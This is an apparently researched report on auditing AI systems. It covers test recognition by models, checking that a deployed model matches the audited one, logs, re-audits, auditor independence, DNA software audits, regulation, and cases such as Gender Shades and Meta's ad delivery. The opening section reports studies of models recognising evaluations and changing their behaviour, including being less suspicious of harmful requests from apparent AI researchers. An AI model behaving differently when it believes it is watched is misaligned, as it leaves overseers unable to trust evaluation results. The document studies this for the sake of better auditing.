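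*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The exact ranking is less certain, because every judge model rated real transcripts as less test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and asking all models the same fixed questions understated some scores by up to 0.08.

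There is some evidence that models recognise tests unprompted and act on that recognition, though a model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily do either. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators it suspected a test during a check for political sycophancy that the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy". Li and colleagues cite several studies in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising tests.

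A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, so an auditor with access to a model's internals (white-box access) can detect recognition that its answers don't reveal. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that some models also reason more often, and are less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, when the user appears to be a known AI researcher, though the effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their visible reasoning but newer ones no longer do.

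Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Auditors therefore can't correct for this by marking every result down. Li and colleagues designed their software to measure how recognisable a set of tests is, so an auditor could run it on the audit's own questions and publish the result. If the questions are easy to recognise, the auditor should rely more on evidence from live use.

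Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations don't help anticipate new problems. Both points hold, because live samples show how often known failures occur, while tests can find rare or dangerous failures before anyone gets hurt.

### Testing whether two models are the same

An auditor can check statistically whether the public is getting the audited model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only black-box access:

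1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, such as unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the public service.
3. Software counts how often two answers have the same word or part of a word in the same position.
4. If answers from the same source resemble each other much more than answers from different sources do, the two models probably differ. To rule out chance, the software shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often it gets a difference as large as the real one.

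In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compression or a hidden watermark, 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the version Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

A difference does not prove deception, since the provider may have compressed the model or made a mistake in its settings. The difference also may not matter ethically, because a model can choose different words and still treat everyone the same. A changed model may also pass, because the test was much weaker at detecting a mild form of compression and could miss a change that affects only rare questions.

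The test also requires a reference that the auditor trusts. Meta publishes Llama's weights, which can serve as that reference. For a private model, the auditor could save a large set of answers during the audit and later compare them with answers from the public service. That would detect a change made after the audit. It should also reveal whether the company gave the auditor a special version, provided the auditor queries the public service as an ordinary user.

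Other methods need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and others that requires a reference model's probabilities as well as its text. The auditor draws one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, then checks where the service's answer ranks among the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks are evenly spread.

### Cryptographic proofs

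A cryptographic proof could let a company show that it reported the audit figures honestly while keeping its model secret. Before the audit, the company publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fits only one set of weights and doesn't reveal them. The auditor then supplies the test cases. The company runs the model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gave these results. The proof discloses nothing else about the model. The auditor's software checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the company's staff.

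This would solve the problem of letting the company run the auditor's tests, but it proves only that the calculation was correct. If the company supplied the applicants' records, the proof can't show that they were representative, or even real. It also can't show that the committed model is the one making live decisions, unless each decision comes with its own proof. For a large model that would take a lot of computing, because generating a proof takes far more than running the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that current regulation doesn't support such proofs.

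### Logs and donated data

Logs from live use show what the system did to real people. To be useful for an audit, each entry should record the time, the input, the output, the version of the model and its instructions, and any decision that followed. The auditor, not the organisation, should choose the sample of entries to check.

The audited organisation keeps its own logs and may lose or leave out entries. An auditor can compare the number of entries with an outside count, such as the number of decision letters sent. The organisation could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a regulator, which would expose later edits but not events it never logged.

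Logging can conflict with privacy. In the benefits chatbot example, the city is not allowed to keep residents' health details for more than 30 days, so an auditor who comes once a year would find complete conversations from only the last month. The auditor could instead draw a small random sample every month, have someone remove the personal details, and keep the marked answers.

Users can also donate their own data, which the organisation doesn't control. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic than data from simulated users. Volunteers are rarely typical, since people with a grievance may be more likely to take part, so an auditor shouldn't use their cases to estimate an error rate.

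Data donated by users is well suited to checking the organisation's evidence. Suppose 60 people donate their loan applications and the answers they received, and the auditor enters the same applications into the test version of the bank's model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, any mismatch needs explaining, even if the volunteers are not typical applicants. If the test and live versions disagree on 5% of applications like theirs, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

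Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the match between the two sources doesn't have to be perfect. In their simulation, the auditor guessed people's gender from their first names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor still detected a substituted model 70% of the time. But the auditor has to estimate the matching error rate from independent data, such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure itself could make real discrepancies look like ordinary errors.

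*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) found that manipulation is easier to detect when an auditor has private information about the right answers, but that companies can exploit an auditor's reliance on public information.

### Random re-audits

Fully evaluating every audited system would be too expensive, so Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators who require audits commit to fully evaluating a small, random share of the systems. Inspectors would run each selected system alongside its developers and auditors to verify the data, and would test whether changing a person's group changes the result. Their company, Eticas, could profit from this scheme, but random inspection is common in other sectors.

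Whether re-auditing deters dishonesty depends on the penalty. Suppose a regulator re-audits 5% of systems a year, and a company would save $100,000 by supplying false data. If a re-audit always exposed the deception, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to make honesty cheaper. If re-audits exposed it only 70% of the time, the penalty would have to be nearly $2.9 million. The fines for breaking New York City's hiring law are at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year.

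By re-auditing a random sample, the regulator can also estimate how reliable audits are in general, which it cannot do by investigating complaints. If 60 random re-audits find no false data, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of audits contain false data that a re-audit would detect. The inspectors should choose the date, give little notice and test the system the public uses, or they could repeat the original auditor's mistake.

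### When does a result expire?

An audit result describes one version of a system, with certain instructions and data, used by certain people for a certain purpose. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* calls one-time audits inherently limited because companies can change their models afterwards. Laws deal with this in different ways, as Cen and Alur summarised in 2024:

| Law | When an audit or assessment is due | Change that requires a new one |
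|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Before sale, then ongoing monitoring | Substantial modification |
| EU data protection law | Before high-risk processing | Change in the risk |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Before use, then on a schedule | Change to the system |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Before first use, then yearly | None listed |

A yearly audit deadline is easy to enforce, but an employer in New York could update its tool the day after an audit and rely on the old result for months. A rule based on "substantial" changes avoids this but usually leaves the company to decide what is substantial. Small updates can have wide effects. When Gao and colleagues briefly retrained a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles.

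A workable rule would combine a time limit with a list of triggers. For the benefits chatbot, the city could require a new audit after any of these:

- a new model from the developer
- a change in the chatbot's instructions
- a major change in the benefit rules
- a new language or group of users
- a serious wrong answer that the audit did not foresee
- a clear rise in the error rate

Gao and colleagues warn that providers may change a model without telling its users, so the city would need a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates.

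Minor updates could get a shorter check. Suppose caseworkers mark the answers to 400 new main-language questions after an update and find 52 wrong (13%), compared with 32 (8%) in the audit. The increase of 5 points (95% interval about 1 to 9 points) is unlikely to be due to chance, and 13% is above the city's 10% limit, so the audit's result no longer holds.

As with long lists of criteria, more checks mean more false alarms. The auditor can require stronger evidence of a change before a check fails, though this will miss some small changes, or repeat a failed check before ordering a full audit. The questions should be new each time, because a vendor who has seen the old ones could improve the chatbot's answers only to those.

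## What makes an auditor independent and competent?

An auditor with full access to a system can still reach the wrong conclusion, either because they lack skill or because a favourable report may help them win the client's next contract. An auditor can be independent without being competent, or the reverse. A scrupulous accountant, for example, may not know how to test a chatbot.

### The client chooses, pays and sets the scope

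When a company commissions its own audit, it picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and agrees on what the auditor will examine. It can therefore choose a lenient firm, switch auditors after a bad report, or leave out the riskiest part of the system. This can affect the results even when everyone is honest, because auditors who give clients the benefit of the doubt will tend to win more work.

In finance, looking for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion is called "opinion shopping". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that AI auditing has hardly any safeguards against it. An auditing firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose customers to one that doesn't. All six researchers behind the paper work for BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits.

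An employer can shop for a favorable audit by quietly hiring several auditors and publishing only a report that passes its tool. If each auditor has a 30% chance of passing a poor hiring tool, and three auditors judge it independently, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. A reader who sees only that report can't tell that the other two exist. Companies listed in the US must announce a change of financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements that came before it. A similar rule for AI audits would make some of this shopping visible.

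Auditors may also have helped to build what they are checking. Desai (2026), in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps an AI developer design its safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. The best-known precedent is the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. A critical audit would have put both fees at risk.

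### Safeguards from finance

Enron collapsed in 2001, and the following year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors of listed companies. AI auditing has copied only some of the safeguards that now apply in finance:

| Safeguard | Accounts of US listed companies | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Independent directors hire the auditor | Usually management |
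| No auditing of one's own advice | Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company they audit | Some laws and standards forbid it, but no general rule does |
| Disclosure of fees | The company publishes what it paid for auditing and for other services | No general requirement |
| Licensing or accreditation | Auditors need a professional licence | Voluntary |
| Outside review | A public board inspects auditing firms at least every three years | Only for accredited firms |

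New York City's law on automated hiring tools excludes auditors who helped develop, use or distribute the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. It does not require anyone to disclose the audit fee.

AI's closest equivalent to the financial auditing model is ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025. It sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An accreditation body checks that the certifying firm has competent staff and controls its conflicts of interest. The firm may not advise a client on the management system it certifies.

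The certificate shows that a company has suitable policies, responsibilities and procedures, such as a way to assess risks. It doesn't show that any particular model is fair, so a certified company could still sell a biased hiring tool. The company also chooses and pays the firm that certifies it.

Several organisations certify or train individual auditors. ForHumanity, a non-profit, runs courses, and the engineering association IEEE trains assessors for its own ethics certificate. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing to people who already hold an auditing qualification. These schemes are voluntary, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* reported in 2024 that auditors still learned mainly on the job. Passing a course doesn't prove that someone can find faults. An examiner could test that by planting faults in a practice system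 and counting how many each candidate finds.

Few people have all the skills an audit may need. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence. In a recent joint service from the AICPA (the US accountants' institute) and the certification company AIUC, accountants examine a company's controls and technical testers check its AI agents every quarter.

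Adding inspectors to check the auditors raises the question of who checks the inspectors, a problem the accounting scholar Michael Power calls the "regress of mistrust". Finance has had this problem for decades, and its safeguards do fail. The accountancy firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion was found to be missing in 2020. But financial auditors at least judge accounts against detailed rules, which makes it easier to show afterwards that an auditor was wrong.

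### Turning a law into criteria

AI auditors need equally firm rules, because a vague question lets them give the answer the client wants. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against public criteria derived from a law or standard. Each criterion must be clear enough for the auditor to decide from the available evidence whether the organisation meets it. The auditor counts as independent if it has no contract with the audited organisation, or if the organisation pays it under strict safeguards.

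The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns what the system does and how the organisation uses it.
2. The organisation submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for instance by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion and an overall opinion.
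5. The organisation receives a certificate that states whether the system passed or failed.

BABL AI has used this method for New York's hiring law since 2022. The law asks for little more than impact ratios, but the company wrote 14 criteria in three groups:

| Group | Example of a criterion | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact (8 criteria) | The organisation has defined which outcomes count as positive | Its reasons for counting interviews rather than job offers |
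| Governance (3) | Someone is accountable for the risk of bias | Records showing that this person can influence changes to the product |
| Risk assessment (3) | The organisation has identified the relevant risks of bias | The assessment and an interview with the people who wrote it |

Findings from each group are useful to the others. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor who checks the impact ratios should ask whether the ratios reflect where candidates are ranked. A tool could select men and women at equal rates but put most of the women on the second page.

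The extra criteria make the audit more informative than the law requires, but none of the 14 sets a minimum impact ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 could meet all 14 if the organisation measured and documented the disparity properly. Someone who sees the certificate could therefore wrongly conclude that the tool is fair.

In BABL AI's version, the organisation tests its own system and the auditor checks its work. The paper argues that this improves independence, since auditors who run the tests themselves may be too attached to their methods to judge them impartially. It also saves money when a company has hundreds of algorithms. However, the organisation then controls most of the evidence, and auditors who run no tests of their own may miss problems the organisation didn't look for. Having a second auditor review the first one's tests would provide the same detachment without leaving the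 testing to the organisation.

### An assurance process and its first trials

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to standardise the auditor's work for any kind of AI system. They use "assurance" to mean an evaluation that takes place throughout a system's life, covers both how people built the system and what it produces, and aims to improve it rather than punish its owner.

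The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of the communities affected. The assessor then interviews them about every stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, and collects data, code and documents. Finally, the assessor grades the process and the results at each stage on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, a team that never considered how people do the task without AI is "lagging" on one part of the first stage.

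The final report gives one of four overall grades. One is for cases where the assessor did not have enough access to judge the system. If an organisation withholds its records, the assessor can give this grade instead of guessing.

Two of the researchers tried the process on two systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents at a private firm, which had already abandoned it. Interviews with four employees suggested that it failed because leaders had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and the developers ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed about it, an end user, wanted to know how the tool would affect people but had no way to find out.

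These are serious problems that a test of model accuracy would miss. But the researchers collected no data on how either system performed and interviewed no one seeking housing. They also knew that the first tool had failed, which makes it easier to find reasons for the failure. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory.

The researchers also interviewed six experts in auditing or governance. Most of them thought the process was broadly sound, though one repeatedly called it too high-level. Three warned that errors could arise, partly because assessors differ in skill and judgement. Nobody has yet had two assessors grade the same system separately to see how much the grade depends on the assessor.

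One expert could not imagine any of their former employers submitting to an outside assessment. Kim and colleagues define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this definition could include an employee in another department, who would work for the same employer as the developers. Their research received funding through a university centre sponsored by PwC, one of the largest sellers of audits and assurance.

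### DNA software that passed its audits

Even with a published standard, an audit can comply without showing that a system works. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, found this in audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which US crime laboratories use to interpret complex DNA samples, such as a mixture from several people. An analyst enters data from the sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

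probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same evidence if the suspect did not.

A ratio far above 1 counts against the suspect, and one far below 1 counts in the suspect's favour.

A laboratory has to audit the software before using it in criminal cases, partly to find its limits, such as the largest number of contributors it can handle reliably. In two federal cases, *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory's audit had established.

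Since 2020, the audits have had a national standard, ASB 018. In another case, *US v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the evidence. Jin and colleagues examined five public audit reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs, and compared them with the standard's requirements and its broader aims. They concluded that all five could count as compliant, although the audits fell short of the aims at every stage:

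| Aim of the standard | What some or all of the audits did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with its users | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate | Accuracy and user input are separate requirements |
| Compare results with expectations set in advance | One laboratory reported missing up to 16% of true contributors and said the software performed "as expected" | Laboratories must "address" accuracy but need not say what is acceptable |
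| Test enough samples | One laboratory used a single four-person sample to see how much results vary between runs | Studies must be "sufficient" |
| Set limits on use | No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample | Laboratories need not state the limits they find |

The software's results depend partly on its users, who estimate how many people contributed to a sample. In one of New York City's audits, analysts underestimated this number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then wrongly excluded some true contributors. A laboratory that tests the software by entering the correct number therefore gets better results than its analysts would in a real case. The New York report also claimed that trained analysts would notice and correct certain errors, but nobody tested this.

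The reports also give reason to doubt that the audits were independent. Colorado's report begins with a memo stating that the software's developer had submitted the summary and data files for the audit. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the developer did at least part of the work. ASB 018 doesn't forbid this, because it often requires a step without specifying who must carry it out.

The study doesn't show that STRmix is unreliable. It covers five reports out of perhaps a hundred. Three of the five are older than the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was unclear, so a strict assessor might have failed some of the audits. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software.

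Still, a laboratory that wants to claim compliance also has reason to choose the permissive reading. If audits from before 2020 already met the standard, it can't have required much change. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, set minimum tests and require the intermediate steps, such as writing down which samples the laboratory intends to analyse. They also want defence lawyers to help write the standards, because laboratories prefer flexible rules.

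For the invented benefits chatbot, a standard that told auditors to "consider" errors in both languages would allow a report that mentions the errors without testing for them. If the standard instead required caseworkers to mark 400 answers in each language, with a limit of 10% wrong, auditors would have much less room to disagree.

### What laws and accords require

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside audits but leaves most of the details open. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, though some reports name SpaceX's AI business, xAI, instead. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the four-point plan includes internal controls, outside assessment and a board-level committee to review the company's progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding",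 but nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditor may therefore start before the company has finished writing the standards. That could help if the auditor criticises a weak draft, but an auditor who helps to write the standards will later be judging its own advice. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

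Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai also runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers from such rules. The gaps are still real, and a buyer reading one of these audits would need the information Desai asks for.

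Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a new Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. Congress has passed no equivalent, though a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on independent verification. Duball reports that Congress is deadlocked on AI and that Trump opposes federal legislation.

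The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but many providers can do it themselves. A company that sells hiring or credit-scoring software checks its own documentation and quality management. A provider of biometric identification needs an independent notified body unless it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body. Notified bodies may not advise the companies they assess, but those companies normally choose and pay them.

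In 2026, the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about auditors. It requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, covering matters such as the risks from their recommendation algorithms. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and must step down after ten years. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform still selects the auditor, but these rules address the worst conflicts of interest, and the AI Act could have adopted them for hiring tools.

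### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
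| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's rights | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's access at Anthropic appears broader, because someone with an employee's access can investigate unexpected problems. OpenAI's evaluators have to stay within an agreed scope, which gives the company a chance to steer them away from problems. But four organisations with different specialities may notice more problems than a single organisation would. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

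The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. Redactions can protect real secrets, such as a method of attack, but a company could also use them to hide embarrassing details. Evaluators could reduce this risk by stating how much the company removed and whether the removals change the conclusions. Delaying a report can do as much harm as redacting it if the company releases the model first.

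Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The access may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank can't send away its examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers. Even evaluators who accept no money depend on the company for access, and may hesitate to publish something that could end it. Working beside the same people for months can also make an evaluator more sympathetic to them. Financial audit rules limit this risk by requiring the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down from that role after five years.

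### Licensed professionals or open access?

These arrangements give a few chosen experts access. Lawmakers could instead license a profession of AI auditors, or open systems to researchers, journalists and the people affected. Current US proposals are closer to licensing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes plans for organisations that would certify AI models against specific claims or requirements. It warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

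Supporters of licensing argue that only accountable professionals can safely be given access to trade secrets, model weights and personal data. A licensed auditor who leaks them or signs a false report can lose the right to practise, whereas a regulator has few ways to penalise an anonymous volunteer. Licensing can also make audits more consistent. Buyers, insurers and courts often need a clear opinion that someone is accountable for, and a journalist's investigation can't certify that a product meets a standard, even though it can expose a fault.

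One argument for open access is that it reduces conflicts of interest. Outsiders who take no money from the audited organisation don't need its approval, and they have found problems that paid auditors had no reason to look for, such as missing flights in American Airlines' booking system and chatbots' errors about abortion law. People affected by a system also know what can go wrong. Hawaiian teachers can spot mistakes about Hawaiian culture that a licensed accountant would miss. Defence lawyers also have a strong motive to find flaws in DNA software.

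Opening audits to outsiders has risks. They may use a poor sample, misread a result or want publicity more than accuracy, and wider access makes privacy harder to protect. But licensing auditors doesn't guarantee quality either. Professional laboratories did the DNA audits, and outsiders could find the weaknesses in them only because a few laboratories had published their reports.

The EU's Digital Services Act combines the two. Very large platforms must pay for a yearly audit and give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks to society. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A national regulator approves them, so the platform can't choose who gets access. Most journalists and community groups don't qualify for this access, although non-profit groups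 that meet some of the same conditions can study data that is already public.

A similar arrangement for hiring tools could give licensed auditors the applicants' records and let anyone submit test applications to the live system. If outsiders found a disparity that the auditor had missed, the regulator could order a second audit and choose who conducts it.

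## Have audits changed what organisations do?

An audit has changed an organisation if the AI system, or what happens to the people it affects, is different from what it would have been without the audit. New policies, training courses and promises may lead to such a change, but they don't prove that it happened. Few studies have looked for evidence of such a change, and the study of AstraZeneca's audit did not.

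Comparing a system before and after an audit can easily give the audit too much credit. Suppose an auditor finds that the benefits chatbot answers 19% of minority-language questions wrongly, and a year later the figure is 11%. The developer may have released a better model during that year, which would have reduced the errors anyway. To check, a researcher could look at similar cities that had no audit. If their chatbots' error rate fell from 18% to 12% over the same year, a drop of 6 points compared with 8 in the audited city, the audit's estimated effect is only 2 points. If each of the four rates is based on 400 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the audit may have had no effect.

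Even this comparison could mislead. Cities that order audits may already be determined to fix their chatbots, or may have just had a scandal, in which case the error rate was probably unusually high and likely to fall without an audit. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing at random which cities to audit first. None of the cases below used random selection, so any claim about cause depends on weaker evidence, such as the timing of a change and the reasons the company gave for it.

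### Face analysis products

The strongest evidence that audits change what organisations do is several years old. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guess whether a face is male or female. Their audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament, whose mix of sexes and skin tones was much more even than in most test sets at the time. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

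The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017, without naming the companies in the text, and published them with the names in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. In the table below, the gap is the highest error rate of any group minus the lowest.

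| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Kairos (not in the first audit) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not in the first audit) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

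IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about six months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points.

The audit probably caused much of this. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and the companies it named improved most on the group it had singled out. This second piece of evidence is weaker, because their products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and could hardly improve there. Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced the same publicity, still had gaps about as wide as those the named companies had started with.

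However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have improved just as fast from a worse starting point, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that their data can't rule this out. The companies that were tested in 2017 could also have tuned their products to this test. They didn't have the photographs, but the published audit explained how to assemble a similar set.

IBM re-tested its own product and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that outside researchers found in their re-test. The figures differed mainly because IBM counted only the answers in which its product had more than 99% confidence, whereas the researchers counted every answer. A company that re-tests its own product can therefore report a much lower error rate than outsiders would find, without falsifying any data.

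Later testing showed that the improvement was narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, many of them on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. This is a different task from guessing someone's sex, so the result doesn't show that the 2018 gains had disappeared, but the industry still had a wider problem after the publicised fault was fixed.

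To deal with the shortage of varied faces, IBM built a face recognition dataset from photographs posted on Flickr by people who had never agreed to appear in one. An auditor who measured only error rates would have recorded this as progress and missed the harm to those people.

In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police until there was a national law. These decisions affected far more people than the 2018 updates. But they came during mass protests for racial equality in the United States, so no one can say how much the audit contributed.

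### Meta's housing advertisements

In the face analysis case, no authority told the companies how much to improve, but Meta, which owns Facebook, has had to meet numerical targets set in a legal settlement.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Journalists, civil rights groups and academics have shown that the software's selection could favour one race or sex even when the advertiser's choices were neutral. Meta changed its targeting tools under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but an outside audit found that the bias persisted.

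The government sued Meta in June 2022 after an investigation by the federal housing department. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within days. It stopped using one targeting tool for housing advertisements, paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

The system compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the advertisements that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the past 30 days, and the other is the group's share of the views of this advertisement. The variance is

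½ × the sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring minus signs.

Suppose women account for 58% of the eligible audience's views but 70% of the views of an advertisement for a flat. The shares for men are then 42% and 30%, and the variance is ½ × (12 + 12) = 12 points. When the variance is too high, the system adjusts Meta's bids in the automatic auction for each viewer's attention, so that the advertisement reaches more men. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates it from surnames and postcodes.

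The settlement doesn't require every advertisement to have a low variance. It sets the share of housing advertisements that must be within a limit, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out:

| Variance limit | Advertisements with at least 300 views | Advertisements with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points | 90.2% | 91.7% |
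| Sex, 5 points | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The consultancy Guidehouse checks the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department had to approve the choice. In one period, Guidehouse found that 81.3% of advertisements with at least 300 views met the 10-point limit for race, and 58.8% met the 5-point limit. Both figures were only slightly above the targets.

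Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the reviewer, Guidehouse, had verified the system's compliance. This was true, but the check was limited. Guidehouse explains that it recalculated the variances from aggregated data supplied by Meta, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This would catch a mistake in Meta's arithmetic but not one in the data. Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal records and ran no test advertisements.

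Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements, at $20 each, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because both versions ran under nearly the same conditions. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it. The system had less to correct for sex, since 15 of 18 advertisements were within 5 points without it.

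The exact variances are uncertain because the researchers couldn't see the shares that Meta uses as its baseline. They estimated them from the average results of the advertisements run with the system on, so those advertisements were bound to look fairly close to the baseline. But the system clearly had an effect, because it brought very different advertisements, including a golf advertisement and one for a hair product aimed at Black women, to similar audiences.

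It is less clear whether this helped anyone find a home. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the system narrowed the difference between groups partly by showing the advertisement to fewer people in both. Imana and colleagues instead divided the advertiser's budget between groups and reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so the loss resulted from Meta's design and was not an unavoidable consequence of fairness.

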